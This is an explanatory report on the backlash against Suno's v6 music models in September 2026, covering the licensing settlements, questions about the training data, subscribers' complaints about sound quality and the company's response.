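# The September 2026 backlash by Suno subscribers against the v6 music models

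## What Suno replaced on 9 September 2026

Suno is an online service that turns a short written description into a complete song, with lyrics, singing and instruments. On 9 September 2026 the company withdrew all its existing music models and released a new generation, v6. It had developed v6 with three music companies, Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, after two years of lawsuits over the recordings its older models learned from. Some subscribers complained about how the new songs sounded. Suno may have made the music worse by changing the training data (the recordings and other material from which a model learns), but judging this requires knowing what v6 learned from, which is harder to establish than some of the launch coverage suggested.

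### The product and the older models

Four former colleagues from the financial technology firm Kensho founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. *Suno*, a company profile from the investment researchers Contrary Research (Tianshi, 2026), describes two ways of using the service. In Simple Mode, a user describes a song, such as a sad acoustic one about rain, and gets two versions of it. In Advanced Mode, the user can also supply lyrics, upload audio, choose a male or female voice, and set how strange the song may be and how closely it should follow the requested style. A pair of songs costs 10 credits, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*.

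The plans differ mainly in how many credits they include. Free users get 50 a day, enough for ten songs. Pro costs $8 to $10 a month and includes 2,500 credits, enough for 500 songs. Premier costs $24 to $30 a month and includes 10,000 credits, enough for 2,000 songs, plus Suno Studio, a browser-based workstation for editing and arranging. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* lists these prices and allowances and also reports the download caps that took effect on 3 September. Only paying subscribers may use their songs commercially. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports more than 2 million subscribers, out of more than 100 million people who have tried the service.

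Suno released a new model every few months. It lists the release dates up to v5 on a help page and covers v4.5-all and v5.5 in its release notes, *What's New*. Tianshi dates v5.5 to March 2026.

| Model | Release | What Suno advertised |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | autumn 2023 | songs of up to 1 minute 20 seconds |
| v3 | spring 2024 | songs of up to 2 minutes |
| v3.5 | summer 2024 | up to 4 minutes, better song structure |
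| v4 | November 2024 | better vocals |
| v4.5 | May 2025 | up to 8 minutes, closer adherence to the prompt |
| v4.5+ | July 2025 | adding vocals or instruments to a track |
| v5 | September 2025 | better audio quality, more authentic vocals |
| v4.5-all | between v5 and v5.5 | a better free model |
| v5.5 | March 2026 | richer arrangements, the user's own voice, custom models |

Suno had kept its older models available when it released new ones. In May 2026, paying users could choose among six models, from v3.5 to v5.5, by Tianshi's count, so a subscriber who disliked v5 could keep using v4.5.

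### The lawsuits and Warner's terms

In June 2024 Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner sued Suno in Boston, accusing it of training its models on their recordings without permission. The Recording Industry Association of America coordinated the case. Suno told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings, and argued that training on copyrighted music is fair use under American law.

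In 2026 a hacker passed some of Suno's source code, dating from 2023 and 2024, to reporters. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists the hours of audio that programmers had noted in the code for each source. Two collections whose labels point to YouTube Music held 152,162 and 113,879 hours. The stock music library Pond5 accounted for 62,117, the International Music Score Library Project for 19,514, the lyrics site Genius for 17,615 and the streaming service Deezer for 12,287. With three smaller collections the total comes to about 382,000 hours, about 70 per cent of it from the two YouTube Music collections. At three to four minutes a song, that is six or seven million tracks, well short of the tens of millions that Suno admitted to, so the list is probably incomplete or records an early stage. Tianshi reports that Suno spent $32 million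 on computing and $2,000 on data from its founding to January 2024.

Warner left the case in November 2025 by settling with Suno and becoming its partner. The two companies presented the deal as a collaboration on "next-generation licensed AI music", as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reported. Suno agreed to launch more advanced, licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. The announcement also outlined the later download caps. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) describes the deal more strongly, saying Suno would shut down its original model and build a new one with the labels on "fully-licensed material".

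This settlement best explains why Suno replaced its models the following September. The other legal setbacks came after Suno had committed to replacing them, mostly in the last weeks before the launch, though they did make returning to the old training data less attractive.

Universal and Sony stayed in the Boston case and expanded it. In September 2025 they had asked the court to let them add a claim of "stream ripping", the unauthorised downloading of songs from YouTube, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). In May 2026 they moved to raise the number of works at issue from 560 to more than 61,000, after searching Suno's training data with Audible Magic, a program that recognises recordings by their acoustic fingerprint. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the total could in theory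 exceed $9 billion. The labels filed their amended complaint, including the YouTube claim, on 25 August. In its answer on 1 September, Suno admitted that it had used yt-dlp, a download program, to obtain training audio from YouTube. It disputed the labels' standing to bring the claim and accused them of anticompetitive conduct.

Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) lists the status of the other cases on launch day. On 31 July the Munich Regional Court had ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German performance rights organisation. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright by training on protected works without permission. GEMA's Danish counterpart, Koda, had sued in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, sued on 2 September. The publisher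 Round Hill Music sued on 17 August for damages that it said could reach or exceed $1 billion. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action on 1 September over the use of their names and likenesses. In Boston the two sides had until 30 September to finish gathering evidence, and no American court had yet decided whether fair use covers what Suno did.

### The launch

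In a post on 10 August, *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), Suno promised new models that were better "on every metric we've ever measured" and said it would withdraw all earlier ones. It launched the new models on 9 September with a post by its chief executive, Mikey Shulman.

Suno uses the name v6 for both the whole generation and its flagship model, which only Pro and Premier subscribers can use. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, calls the flagship reliable and precise, the model for people who know what they want. Subscribers also get v6-wild, which he describes as less predictable and more varied. v6-mini is faster and also open to free users. All three can generate up to eight minutes at a time, the same limit as v4.5. Most of what Suno presented as new gives users more control. They can change one word of a lyric, ask in plain language for a gospel choir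 in the chorus, or combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another.

Nobody can generate a new song with a retired model. Songs already made stay in the user's library, unchanged. Subscribers can still extend, remix or cover them, but only with v6, and Suno warned in its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* that the results "may sound different from the original generation". The custom models that subscribers had built on v5.5 by uploading their own tracks moved to v6 automatically. For those who preferred an older model, Suno offered a tutorial on getting similar results from the new ones. Subscribers lost the choice of models they had in May and could no longer compare v5.5 with v6 by running the same prompt through both.

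### What v6 learned from

Nearly everything known about the training data comes from interviews that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, gave around the launch. Shulman's post names the partners but does not describe the data. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch". In machine learning, this normally means training a model without reusing an earlier model's weights, so v6 should not be v5.5 with further training on licensed music. He said the new training data combines music licensed from the partners with "user data" and includes nothing from Universal or Sony. He also played down the data's importance, saying that much of a model's improvement comes from research and tuning.

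The three partners had not contributed equally by launch day. The evidence is strongest for Warner's music. Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and he told Music Business Worldwide that Warner itself had worked out "which music to hand over". Suno therefore received only a selection of Warner's catalogue, and neither company has published the list.

BMG's share is less clear. MusicRadar counts BMG recordings among the licensed material in v6, while Suno told Music Business Worldwide only that BMG's music "has begun being added". Believe, which distributes music for independent musicians and owns the self-release service TuneCore, announced its partnership on 8 September, the day before the launch. Only artists and labels that opt in take part, and Axios reported that their music, like BMG's, was "now being added". Adding recordings to a model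 of this kind requires further training, so the wording suggests that Suno meant to keep updating v6 after its release. The v6 that subscribers first heard on 9 September was probably trained on Warner's selection, perhaps some BMG recordings, and little or nothing from Believe.

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" means preference data, not audio that users have uploaded. The company makes songs in pairs, so it can record signals of which version a user liked better, and it learns from these which elements of a song people tend to enjoy. Suno also gave users free credits for rating other people's clips in an earlier feature, Listen & Rank, and told them that every rating helped improve its models.

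Suno's terms of service would allow much more than that. Under the version in effect since 3 September, the company holds a perpetual and irrevocable licence over both what users submit and what the models generate for them, and may use this material to improve its AI models without further permission. The licence continues after a user stops using the service, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026), an archive entry on the document. These terms are not evidence that Suno used uploads this way for v6.

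In its clarification, Suno ruled out uploaded audio but did not mention the songs that its older models generated. A record of which of two songs someone preferred is of little use in training without the songs themselves, or a second model that has learned to score songs from such pairs. Suno collected years of these judgements on songs by its older models, and Axios reports that v6 incorporates "preference learnings" from them. The old, unlicensed training data may therefore have influenced v6 through listeners' choices among the older models' songs. Suno has not explained how large any such influence is, or whether it used any of the old generated audio in the training itself.

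### How far "licensed-only" is true

Some reports went further than Brody did. Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten*, an article in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, that the new model, unlike its predecessors, was to rely exclusively on licensed data. Axios's account of the Warner settlement also used the phrase "fully-licensed material", but it described what Suno agreed to build, not what it delivered.

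By Suno's own account, v6 also learned from preference data, so "licensed-only" is not literally accurate. The term could more charitably mean that every recording in the training data was licensed. That may well be true, and nothing on record contradicts it, but Brody does not claim this in his published statements. He told Engadget that the new data "differs from" the old, which would be true even if the two overlapped. He was firmer with The Verge. AInauten's summary of The Verge's article, *Suno releases its first AI music model made with record industry help*, quotes him as saying that the new set "does not include the same data" as the old one. Still, according to the summary, it is unclear whether v6's training data is completely free of "dubiously obtained content". Leaving out Universal and Sony does not settle the matter either, because the older models also drew on stock libraries,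 independent musicians and podcasts, and a company could collect new material from such sources without reusing any old files.

Brody declined to give specifics when Engadget asked how the models work (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, called the lack of detail "a significant gap" for a launch that rested on the difference between licensed and disputed models. Suno did not say how many hours of audio it used, how much came from each partner, or whether the partners and users were the only sources. The older models had an outside check, the labels' search with Audible Magic, but the launch coverage mentions none for v6.

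The missing figure for hours of music matters most to the complaints about sound. Suno trained the older models on nearly all the music of decent quality it could find online. Warner's selection from its own catalogue is almost certainly smaller and, depending on what Warner chose, may also be narrower in style. Nobody outside Suno and its partners can tell whether v6 was trained on half as much music as v5.5 or a hundredth as much.

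## The subscribers' complaints and threats to cancel

Critics say that songs made with v6 sound muffled, generic and soulless, and that the service is no longer worth paying for, but direct evidence of these complaints is scarce. Web and news searches found no dated post in which an identifiable subscriber says any of this about v6 or threatens to cancel over its sound. As a result, there are no votes or replies to count and no before-and-after recordings to compare.

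Subscribers may still have complained. Suno's most active users air their grievances on Discord and Reddit. Zinstrel's *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*, an August 2026 issue of an AI music newsletter, reported that daily users there were already calling v5.5 a step backward. Ordinary search engines do not show Discord conversations, and app-store reviews, Trustpilot and YouTube comments may hold more complaints. But the size of the backlash is unknown, and the case against v6 has to be pieced together from the charges themselves, complaints about older models and the few reactions to v6 on record.

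### Reactions in the first days

The comments on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new software, were mostly friendly. One user had loved Suno since its first version but had not yet tried v6, so the praise was not for the new model's sound. In the only somewhat tense exchange, a commenter explained that v4.5 had to be retired because models trained before the deals with the music companies were awkward to keep running.

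Schmahl's *Suno v6*, a news article for musicians about the launch, drew three comments, all hostile. The commenters object to AI music or to the labels' part in it, and none mentions having used v6. The writer behind roo, a newsletter that sells packs of ready-made prompts, also complained that week, but about the cost of releasing a song.

The fullest early account written for users, Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026), is favourable. This Dutch guide, published on 14 September, reports that v6 follows instructions better than v5 did. For example, a user can write "whispered" next to a section of the lyrics and hear it in the song. The guide also warns that old v5 prompts will give disappointing results in v6, because vagueness in a prompt now hurts the results more. Its sources include Suno's announcement and another prompt guide, so some of these claims may not come from the author's own listening.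 Still, the warning describes one way a long-standing subscriber could have got worse songs on 9 September while a newcomer got good ones.

### What "muffled", "generic" and "soulless" would mean in the sound

A muffled recording is weak at high frequencies, which carry much of the detail in cymbals, consonants and plucked strings. The software vendor MasterForge measured this weakness in an older model, v5, by comparing it with v5.5 on a dense thrash metal track. Between 2 and 14 kilohertz, the v5 version was 10 to 15 decibels weaker than the v5.5 version. A drop of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power, and most listeners hear it as roughly half as loud.

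MasterForge also measured shimmer, a metallic flutter that AI music generators often add to high sounds. The muffled v5 track scored 3.48 per cent, better than a simpler track at 8.49 per cent. MasterForge concluded that v5 had reduced the shimmer by suppressing the high frequencies, which also removed the attack of the guitars and the edge of the voice. This was one track, measured by a company with something to sell, and it involved neither v6 nor licensed data. But it shows that a song can improve on a technical measure while sounding worse, so even if v6 is better on every metric, as Suno claims, subscribers who say it sounds muffled could still be right.

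"Muffled" can also mean that the instruments blur together, which can happen even in a mix with plenty of treble. Subscribers had reason to expect better, because Creator Handbook had credited v5 with clearer separation between sounds.

"Generic" covers two different complaints. One is that the songs have the same singer, chord changes and build to the chorus, whatever the request. The other is that a song ignores what was distinctive in the prompt and falls back on an average example of the genre. A model could follow every instruction and still give each song much the same voice. Comparing many songs from different prompts would test the first complaint, and comparing each song with its own prompt would test the second.

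Which model a subscriber used also matters. Someone who tried only the flagship, and not v6-wild, heard the model that Suno had built to be predictable. Digimuziek advises users whose songs come out too generic to check the Style Influence slider first. It controls how closely a song follows the requested style and is set to 50 per cent by default. Digimuziek also found that two versions from the same prompt can differ more than versions from deliberately changed prompts. If so, a few disappointing songs are weak evidence about the model.

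Subscribers who had built custom models on v5.5 may have had more to lose. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* singled out custom models and the use of one's own voice as ways to make songs that felt "less generic and more recognizably theirs". If the custom models no longer sounded like their owners after Suno moved them to v6, those subscribers could fairly call the results "generic", even if v6 were no more generic than v5.5 for everyone else.

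"Soulless" is the hardest of the three to define. Part of it is measurable. In a flat performance, the verse and chorus are about equally loud, and the singer holds every note with the same weight and vibrato. The rest is a judgement about whether the performance seems to mean anything, and listeners to the same recording can disagree about that. The complaint is older than v6. According to Creator Handbook, critics had found the vocals of v5 polished but impersonal. It also directly contradicts the launch post, in which Shulman called the v6 models "more expressive".

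### The case against the training data

The critics' argument has three steps:

1. Songs made with v6 sound worse than songs made with the older models.
2. Suno changed the training data between the older models and v6.
3. Therefore the new training data made the songs worse.

The first step in the critics' argument relies on listening, and their best support for it is experience. A Pro subscriber who has used most of the plan's credits for a year has heard thousands of Suno songs, and may notice a loss of treble or a recurring singer that a reviewer on launch day would miss. This experience is a reason to take such listeners seriously, though it does not show that they are right. Suno made their claim harder to check by retiring the models that subscribers would have used for comparison.

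Critics can support the second step with Suno's own account of switching from nearly all the decent-quality music files on the open internet to a selection its partners had approved.

On 18 September, nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony sued Suno again in the federal court in Massachusetts, this time over v6. They call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree", 葉 (2026) reported in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*. They argue that its training still relies on data from users' interactions with the older models, which Suno had built by copying recordings on a massive scale. In their view, training a new model on an infringing model's output only launders the infringement. In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) summed up the alleged practice as a roundabout way of training on unlicensed music.

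The labels could be right that too little changed with v6 even if subscribers are right that too much did, because the recordings used for training may be largely new while the preference data came from the older models. In that case, the claim that the training data changed would hold for the recordings but not for everything Suno used. The claim would be weaker still if Suno also trained v6 on songs generated by the older models, because v6 would then have been trained directly on music with the old sound. The labels have so far only alleged this. Suno's spokesperson said the training drew on licensed content, community interactions and what the team had learned over the years.

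The third step is plausible, but its conclusion follows only if none of the many other changes Suno made on 9 September could have had the same effect. A model can learn only from the music it is given, so a smaller or narrower collection could leave it with fewer kinds of voices, instruments and production to imitate, and the timing fits.

### Threats to cancel and the subscriber figures

A threat to cancel doesn't commit a subscriber to leaving, and it often expresses anger more than intention. Even a real decision to leave can take months to show, because subscribers can pay by the year. One who paid for a year in August and turned against v6 in September would be covered until the following summer.

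The best-known figures for Suno's subscribers and revenue predate v6. In February 2026, Shulman announced on LinkedIn that Suno had 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount it would earn in a year if its current subscriptions continued. Whittaker (2026), in *Suno Backlash, Creator Economy, and the AI Audio Gold Rush*, traces both figures to that post through TechCrunch. Zinstrel's *Prepare Now for the Post-Suno Era* repeated them in April and added that users were generating seven million songs a day. Schmahl reported that Suno's fact sheet at the September launch still gave "over 2 million" subscribers and the February revenue figure.

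These figures cannot show whether the complaints had an effect, since they all come from launch day or earlier. Revenue of $300 million from 2 million subscribers is $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month. If 100,000 people left, Suno would lose 5 per cent of its subscribers and about $15 million a year, which would matter to the company. Yet if it had grown to 2.2 million subscribers by then, it could still truthfully claim more than 2 million afterwards. On 2 December Crosley, in *Suno Guide*, still listed the pre-launch price for Pro, so Suno had not cut it to keep subscribers. This is at most weak evidence that there had been no mass departure.

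Forum posts cannot show how widespread the discontent was, because the people who write them are not typical subscribers. John Strohm, a musician and musicians' rights advocate who refuses to use Suno, read r/SunoAI to understand those who do. In *Suno: Bad for Music, Bad for AI* he describes passionate users, some of whom claim to listen only to their own Suno songs. Such people would be the first to notice a decline and the most likely to post about it. If 10,000 of them complained, the forum would seem to be in revolt, but they would be half of one per cent of all subscribers. Some people who post may be free users, who have no subscription to cancel and can try only v6-mini.

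Subscribers had a second reason to cancel that month: a download cap that took effect on 3 September, six days before v6 arrived. The cap is 20 songs a month on Pro and 60 on Premier, with no limit for Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio. Free users get seven downloads in total. A Pro subscriber paying $10 a month can make 500 songs but download only 20, which works out to 50 cents per download. The cap would anger people who sell or release their music no matter how good v6 sounded.

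Some of the resentment was even older. A reader commenting on Zinstrel's August issue accused Suno of ignoring feedback, deleting comments and quadrupling prices without notice, but also called the models "still, pretty great". Subscribers who cancelled in September could have done so over any of these complaints, so even a documented rise in cancellations would not show that v6 sounded worse.

### Udio and the other places to go

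Suno's rival Udio had imposed a harsher change on its users a year earlier. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner that November, and became what AI Law Wiki calls a "walled garden", where users can no longer download or export songs. Under the Universal settlement, Udio also stopped letting users own what they made, according to *Suno Leads on Commercial Ownership*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra.

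It is not known how many people left Udio, so its losses cannot be used to forecast Suno's. Udio users could no longer download songs to use elsewhere, such as in a video. Suno's subscribers can still download songs and use them commercially, within the cap. Some say the quality has fallen, but others may not mind. This difference suggests that Suno will lose a smaller share of its users than Udio did.

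After the settlement, Udio's users could also move to Suno, which Sacra considered the only major service of its kind that let people own their songs. A Suno subscriber leaving in September 2026 had no equivalent, and Udio was of little use to anyone who wanted to take songs elsewhere. Zinstrel names Soundverse, Mozart and ElevenMusic as the challengers. They compete on licensing, on a clear record of where their music comes from and on ways for creators to earn money, with ElevenMusic furthest ahead on the last. They are real alternatives for subscribers angry about the download cap, but their emphasis on licensing makes them an unlikely choice for those who believe that licensed data ruined v6.

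Switching to another service would not protect subscribers from the same experience. By March 2026, a user on the forum of Tunee, another music service, had complained in a post titled *Massive Downgrade Since Mureka Integration (Model options)* that a new model made every song sound like "generic AI garbage". The user wanted the old version back and had a month of credits that were going to expire.

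Many of Suno's users seemed unlikely to leave even before v6. Zinstrel cites a measurement by the Sonic Intelligence Academy that more than 90 per cent of AI music creators used Suno more than any other tool. Thousands of them gather at daily online listening parties, where most of the links shared are to Suno, so leaving can mean losing an audience. One creator who shared the newsletter's doubts about the company said, "I don't know what to do about it". Another would give up AI music if Suno shut down or changed beyond recognition.

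The new models also gave subscribers who release their music a reason to stay, even if they disliked the sound of v6. Believe had blocked all Suno songs from distribution in April 2026, Schmahl reports, but songs made with v6, unlike those made with the older models, were to become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore.

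## Suno's defence of v6 and its answer to subscribers

In interviews and posts around the launch, Suno argued that v6 makes better music than the older models and that the recordings a model is trained on matter less than critics assume. Searches found no direct reply from the company to complaints that the songs sound muffled or soulless. The closest is the advice on its help pages for people who preferred an older model.

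### The claims and the evidence for them

Speed is the easiest of Suno's claims to check. Jack Brody, the chief product officer, said in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* that users can now hear a song within seconds of writing a prompt. Crosley, who made thousands of tracks with the older models, says the wait used to be about 30 seconds, but Suno has given no figure for v6.

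The claim that v6 follows instructions better is also fairly easy to test, because users can hear whether the requested change happened. One prompt can now combine songs, playlists, recordings, images and video. Suno says users no longer need to know whether a job calls for the Cover, Remix or Extend tool when they work in Simple Mode. These improvements don't address the complaints about sound, though, because a song can follow its prompt exactly and still sound dull.

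Suno has published almost no evidence for its claims that v6 is "more expressive" and "higher quality". DataNorth's *Suno launches v6, v6-wild and v6-mini* notes that Suno released no benchmark scores, listening-test results or parameter counts (a rough measure of a model's size). Shulman claims that v6-mini gives "better, faster results than any free model on any music creation platform", without naming a rival or a test. Suno presumably has internal results, since it wrote in August that the new models were better on every metric it had measured, but it did not name the metrics.

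Brody told Engadget that Suno had tuned the models to be "subjectively the best models on the market", which suggests that listeners' preferences were an important measure. An average preference can hide a large minority. If, hypothetically, 60 per cent of subscribers preferred v6 and 40 per cent preferred v5.5, Suno could truthfully report a clear win even though some 800,000 of its 2 million subscribers thought the music had got worse. Only Suno could supply the real percentages.

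Shulman also points to Suno's work with musicians, including weekly writing camps where artists and producers show the team how they use Suno. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that Suno hadn't impressed him several years ago but that he now uses it to turn rough ideas into demos. Gatie is not a neutral source, because he is working with Suno on a way for fans to remix his songs. He was also comparing Suno now with Suno several years ago, which is weak evidence of whether v6 improved on v5.5.

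### "Not the data it is trained on"

Brody gave his fullest defence in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). Asked how v6 could improve on earlier models without recordings from Universal and Sony, he said that a lot of what makes the models better is "actually not the data it is trained on". He credited research, the models' architecture and the way Suno tunes them on users' preferences.

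Architecture is the design of the model, including how it represents sound and how it keeps track of what has already happened in a song. Two designs trained on the same recordings can produce quite different results. Preference tuning adjusts the trained model so that it produces more of what users liked. Brody used "research" to mean technical advances and what the team had learned about users' wishes, but he named no particular advance.

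Suno's history gives this argument some support. By the time it answered the 2024 lawsuit, the company had already used nearly all the decent music online, yet reviewers heard improvements in the models it released afterwards: v4, v4.5, v5 and v5.5. Much of that progress probably came from engineering and tuning, or from better selection and labelling of music Suno already had.

But improving a model without adding much music is different from improving it after removing most of the music. Better engineering may have raised the quality of v6 while narrower training data lowered it, so v6 could beat v5.5 and still fall short of what the same engineering would have achieved with the old recordings. To find out, Suno would have to train the v6 design on both collections and compare the results, which it has strong legal reasons not to do.

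By the launch, Brody was presenting the change of training data mainly as a condition of Suno's partnerships. He told Music Business Worldwide that training without Universal and Sony was part of making Suno's partners and the industry "more comfortable", and did not claim that the new recordings had improved the music. Shulman had emphasised quality when Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, writing in a passage Crosley quotes that the partnership would let Suno build models from "high-quality licensed music".

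If tuning matters as much as he says, the problems with v6 could come from its tuning, even if the licensed recordings did no harm.

### v6-wild as a remedy for sameness

According to roo, Brody had already said that one way this can happen is that a model overfits to what people enjoy on average, which drags its songs towards pop. A user might ask for an abrasive folk song and get one with a smoother voice and a more familiar chorus, because listeners tended to prefer songs like that. v6-wild is less closely tuned to average taste.

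Brody told Engadget that musicians often want "a brainstorming partner" rather than the single best output, and he called v6-wild Suno's most creative model yet. Suno released v6-wild on launch day, which shows that the company knew about the problem of sameness and had built a model to reduce it before the September complaints.

Suno's *What's new in v6?* describes v6-wild as producing results that "push further from the prompt". A subscriber who has a particular song in mind and uses v6-wild to make it sound less generic must therefore give up some control. A Japanese reviewer, whose launch-day notes roo summarises, found about half of the v6-wild songs broken and unusable. At that rate, each usable song would cost 10 credits instead of 5, though one person's first day is a small sample.

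Shulman suggests finding ideas in v6-wild and refining them in the flagship. This might work well for a melody or an unusual combination of instruments, but it might also smooth away the roughness that made the idea appealing, since the flagship is more closely tuned to average taste. Suno's descriptions of v6-wild don't suggest that it would fix a muffled sound, so at best it addresses the complaint that the songs are generic.

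### Advice for people who preferred an older model

In its v6 FAQ, Suno tells people who preferred an older model that it designed the new family to support "all the ways you have liked creating with past models". The FAQ links to a YouTube tutorial on achieving the results of a favourite older model, *Suno v6: How to Transition Your Workflow*, dated 10 September. But the video's written description, which Crosley quotes, reads, "The goal is not to make v6 behave exactly like an older model."

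For someone who misses the sound of v5.5, this is a large difference. The FAQ offers the old results, while the video teaches a new way of working. According to Crosley, the description starts users on v6-wild and the Variety control. Suno's other help pages and Digimuziek's guide fill in the rest of a practical routine:

1. Choose v6-wild from the model menu, as the video's description recommends. In Suno's *Current Models*, the company recommends the flagship to users who want the most control, so a subscriber trying to recreate a specific song may need to test both.
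2. Set the Variety slider, which can rewrite the style prompt. At 0, the user keeps full control of the wording.
3. Rewrite the old prompt in ordinary language. Digimuziek suggests describing the period, type of voice, instruments, production and tempo, then adding directions for each section inside the lyrics.
4. Move anything unwanted to the Exclude Styles field. Digimuziek warns that v6 can read "no male voice" in the main style prompt as a request for one.
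5. Listen to both versions before changing the prompt again. For a song of more than two minutes, consider Max Mode.

Only the choice of v6-wild and the Variety control come from the video's description. Crosley also cautions that Suno has published no guidance on how v6 treats the bracketed tags that many users put in their lyrics. Subscribers who had a collection of reliable tags would have to retest them. No published comparison shows that any of these steps recovers the sound of v5.5.

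A custom model may be a more direct way to get an old sound. Suno lets subscribers fine-tune v6 on their own tracks, which roo reports takes at least six songs, 100 credits and two to five minutes. A Pro subscriber could try it with six favourite v5.5 songs, using 4 per cent of the monthly allowance. The result might pick up the songs' voices and arrangements, but it would still be based on v6, and it is unknown how much of v5.5's sound would survive.

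### Max Mode

Max Mode is a setting that costs more credits and makes v6, in Suno's words, "spend more on getting it right". The company recommends it for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping vocals and style consistent throughout a track. It also suggests it for covers that should stay close to the original and for transferring one song's style to another. Suno says standard mode is enough for quick ideas and shorter songs.

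Most pop songs last longer than two minutes, so the recommendation applies to most finished songs. Suno says v6 costs the same as v5.5, but a subscriber who follows the recommendation for full-length songs will pay more.

Suno does not say how many extra credits Max Mode uses. roo, citing a user's launch-day testing, reports that it doubles the credits per song, which would cut the Pro allowance from 500 songs a month to 250. roo considers the setting almost free in practice, because Pro subscribers can download only 20 songs a month. That is reasonable for someone who uses it on a few promising songs, but less so for someone who revises heavily. With the older models, Crosley typically used 50 to 100 credits on a polished track. Twenty such tracks would take 1,000 to 2,000 credits, or 2,000 to 4,000 at double the rate, and Pro includes 2,500 a month.

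Some disappointed subscribers may therefore have judged v6 on long songs made without the setting Suno recommends for such songs. This could explain a voice that changes halfway through a track. It explains muffled sound less well, because Suno doesn't list clarity or treble among the setting's benefits.

### What Suno changed after the launch

Suno added new features steadily through the autumn, according to its release notes and Crosley's dated references. These are the features most closely related to making and editing music, along with the new subscription plan.

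| Date in 2026 | Change | Plans at release |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | more accurate conversion of MIDI (notes stored as data) to audio in Suno Studio | Premier |
| 1 October | Speech, which generates a spoken performance with a soundtrack | all |
| 8 October | better detection of the first beat in new Studio clips | Premier |
| 15 October | shareable custom models that accept twice as many inputs | Premier |
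| 29 October | clearer clip settings and finer pitch adjustment in Studio | Premier |
| 4 November | starting a song from a MIDI file, using v6-wild | Pro and Premier |
| 13 November | Suno Bridge, a connection to the music program Ableton Live | Premier |
| by 25 November | Platinum, a new plan at $120 a month | Platinum |

None of these is a new version of v6 or a return of an older model. The release notes contain no apology for the sound and no offer of refunds. On 2 December, Crosley still listed v6, v6-wild, v6-mini and the custom models built on v6 as the only models available. Even Platinum subscribers, who pay twelve times the monthly price of Pro, get the same models. The 30 per cent discount on annual plans that Crosley saw advertised in late November was a Black Friday promotion, not a sign of compensation.

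Suno did respond publicly to other criticism. In the update of 29 October, it said many users had reported that the clip settings in Studio were hard to find and too small to read, and it moved them to a larger panel. It also thanked users for feedback when it announced several other Studio changes. Suno may have treated complaints about the sound of v6 differently because it received fewer of them, had no fix ready to announce, or preferred not to draw attention to them.

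Suno may have made improvements to v6 that it didn't list in the release notes. It was still adding music from BMG and Believe at the launch, so the v6 that subscribers used in December may have differed slightly from the one they first heard. Suno could have retuned the model without changing its name. Staff may also have replied to individual subscribers on Discord.

### Whether Suno could have restored the older models

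OpenAI faced a similar protest in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to the older model's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. No settlement with a rightsholder had required the withdrawal, so OpenAI was free to reverse the decision.

Suno had much less freedom because, as Constantin reported on launch day, it had agreed in the Warner settlement to retire its older models. Bringing back v5.5 without Warner's consent would have put Suno in conflict with the partner whose recordings it had used to train v6. It would also have given a new grievance to Universal and Sony, which accuse Suno of infringing their copyright when it trained its past models.

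The Munich ruling of 31 July was another obstacle. Crosley notes that the court largely granted GEMA's claims over six works, including its request for an injunction. It found that Suno's models had memorised the works and could reproduce them recognisably. The judgment was not yet final, but a company appealing against such a judgment would have little reason to put the same models back on sale.

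Warner could have agreed to an exception, but that seems unlikely given how long the industry had already waited. In March 2026, 114 days after the settlement, Ingham was still asking in *Where's V6?* when the promised models would arrive. According to roo, he argued that the deal let Suno appear to have made peace without obliging it to release anything. A return to v5.5 six months later would have seemed to confirm his suspicion.

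A short overlap between v5.5 and v6 might have been easier to arrange. The settlement's full text is not public, so it is unclear whether Suno had to withdraw every older model on the day it launched the new ones. Suno gave subscribers a month's notice, which let them make final songs with v5.5. Even a week with both models would have let them adapt their prompts while comparing v6's output with v5.5's.

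Suno's refusal to restore v5.5 is therefore poor evidence about the size of the backlash. Suno would probably have had to refuse for legal reasons even if most of its subscribers had complained, whereas OpenAI could give way to its users at little legal risk. Suno's legal position does not explain why it published no listening tests or why it offered no refunds. A subscriber who paid $96 for a year of Pro in early July got about two months of v5.5 and earlier models, then ten months of v6.

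## Explanations other than the training data

Suno changed much more than the training recordings on 9 September, and it had changed its subscription terms six days earlier. Subscribers could have had good reason to dislike v6 even if training on licensed music did not make the models worse.

### Prompts written for older models

Regular users keep prompts that have worked for them, and a new model can make those prompts useless. This had happened before v6. Roo Knows (2026), the newsletter that sells ready-made prompts, reported that the jump from v4 to v5.5 "broke a lot of my best prompts", although it considered v5.5 substantially better. Another issue warned that a prompt written correctly for v4.5 could give a "muddier result" on v5.5.

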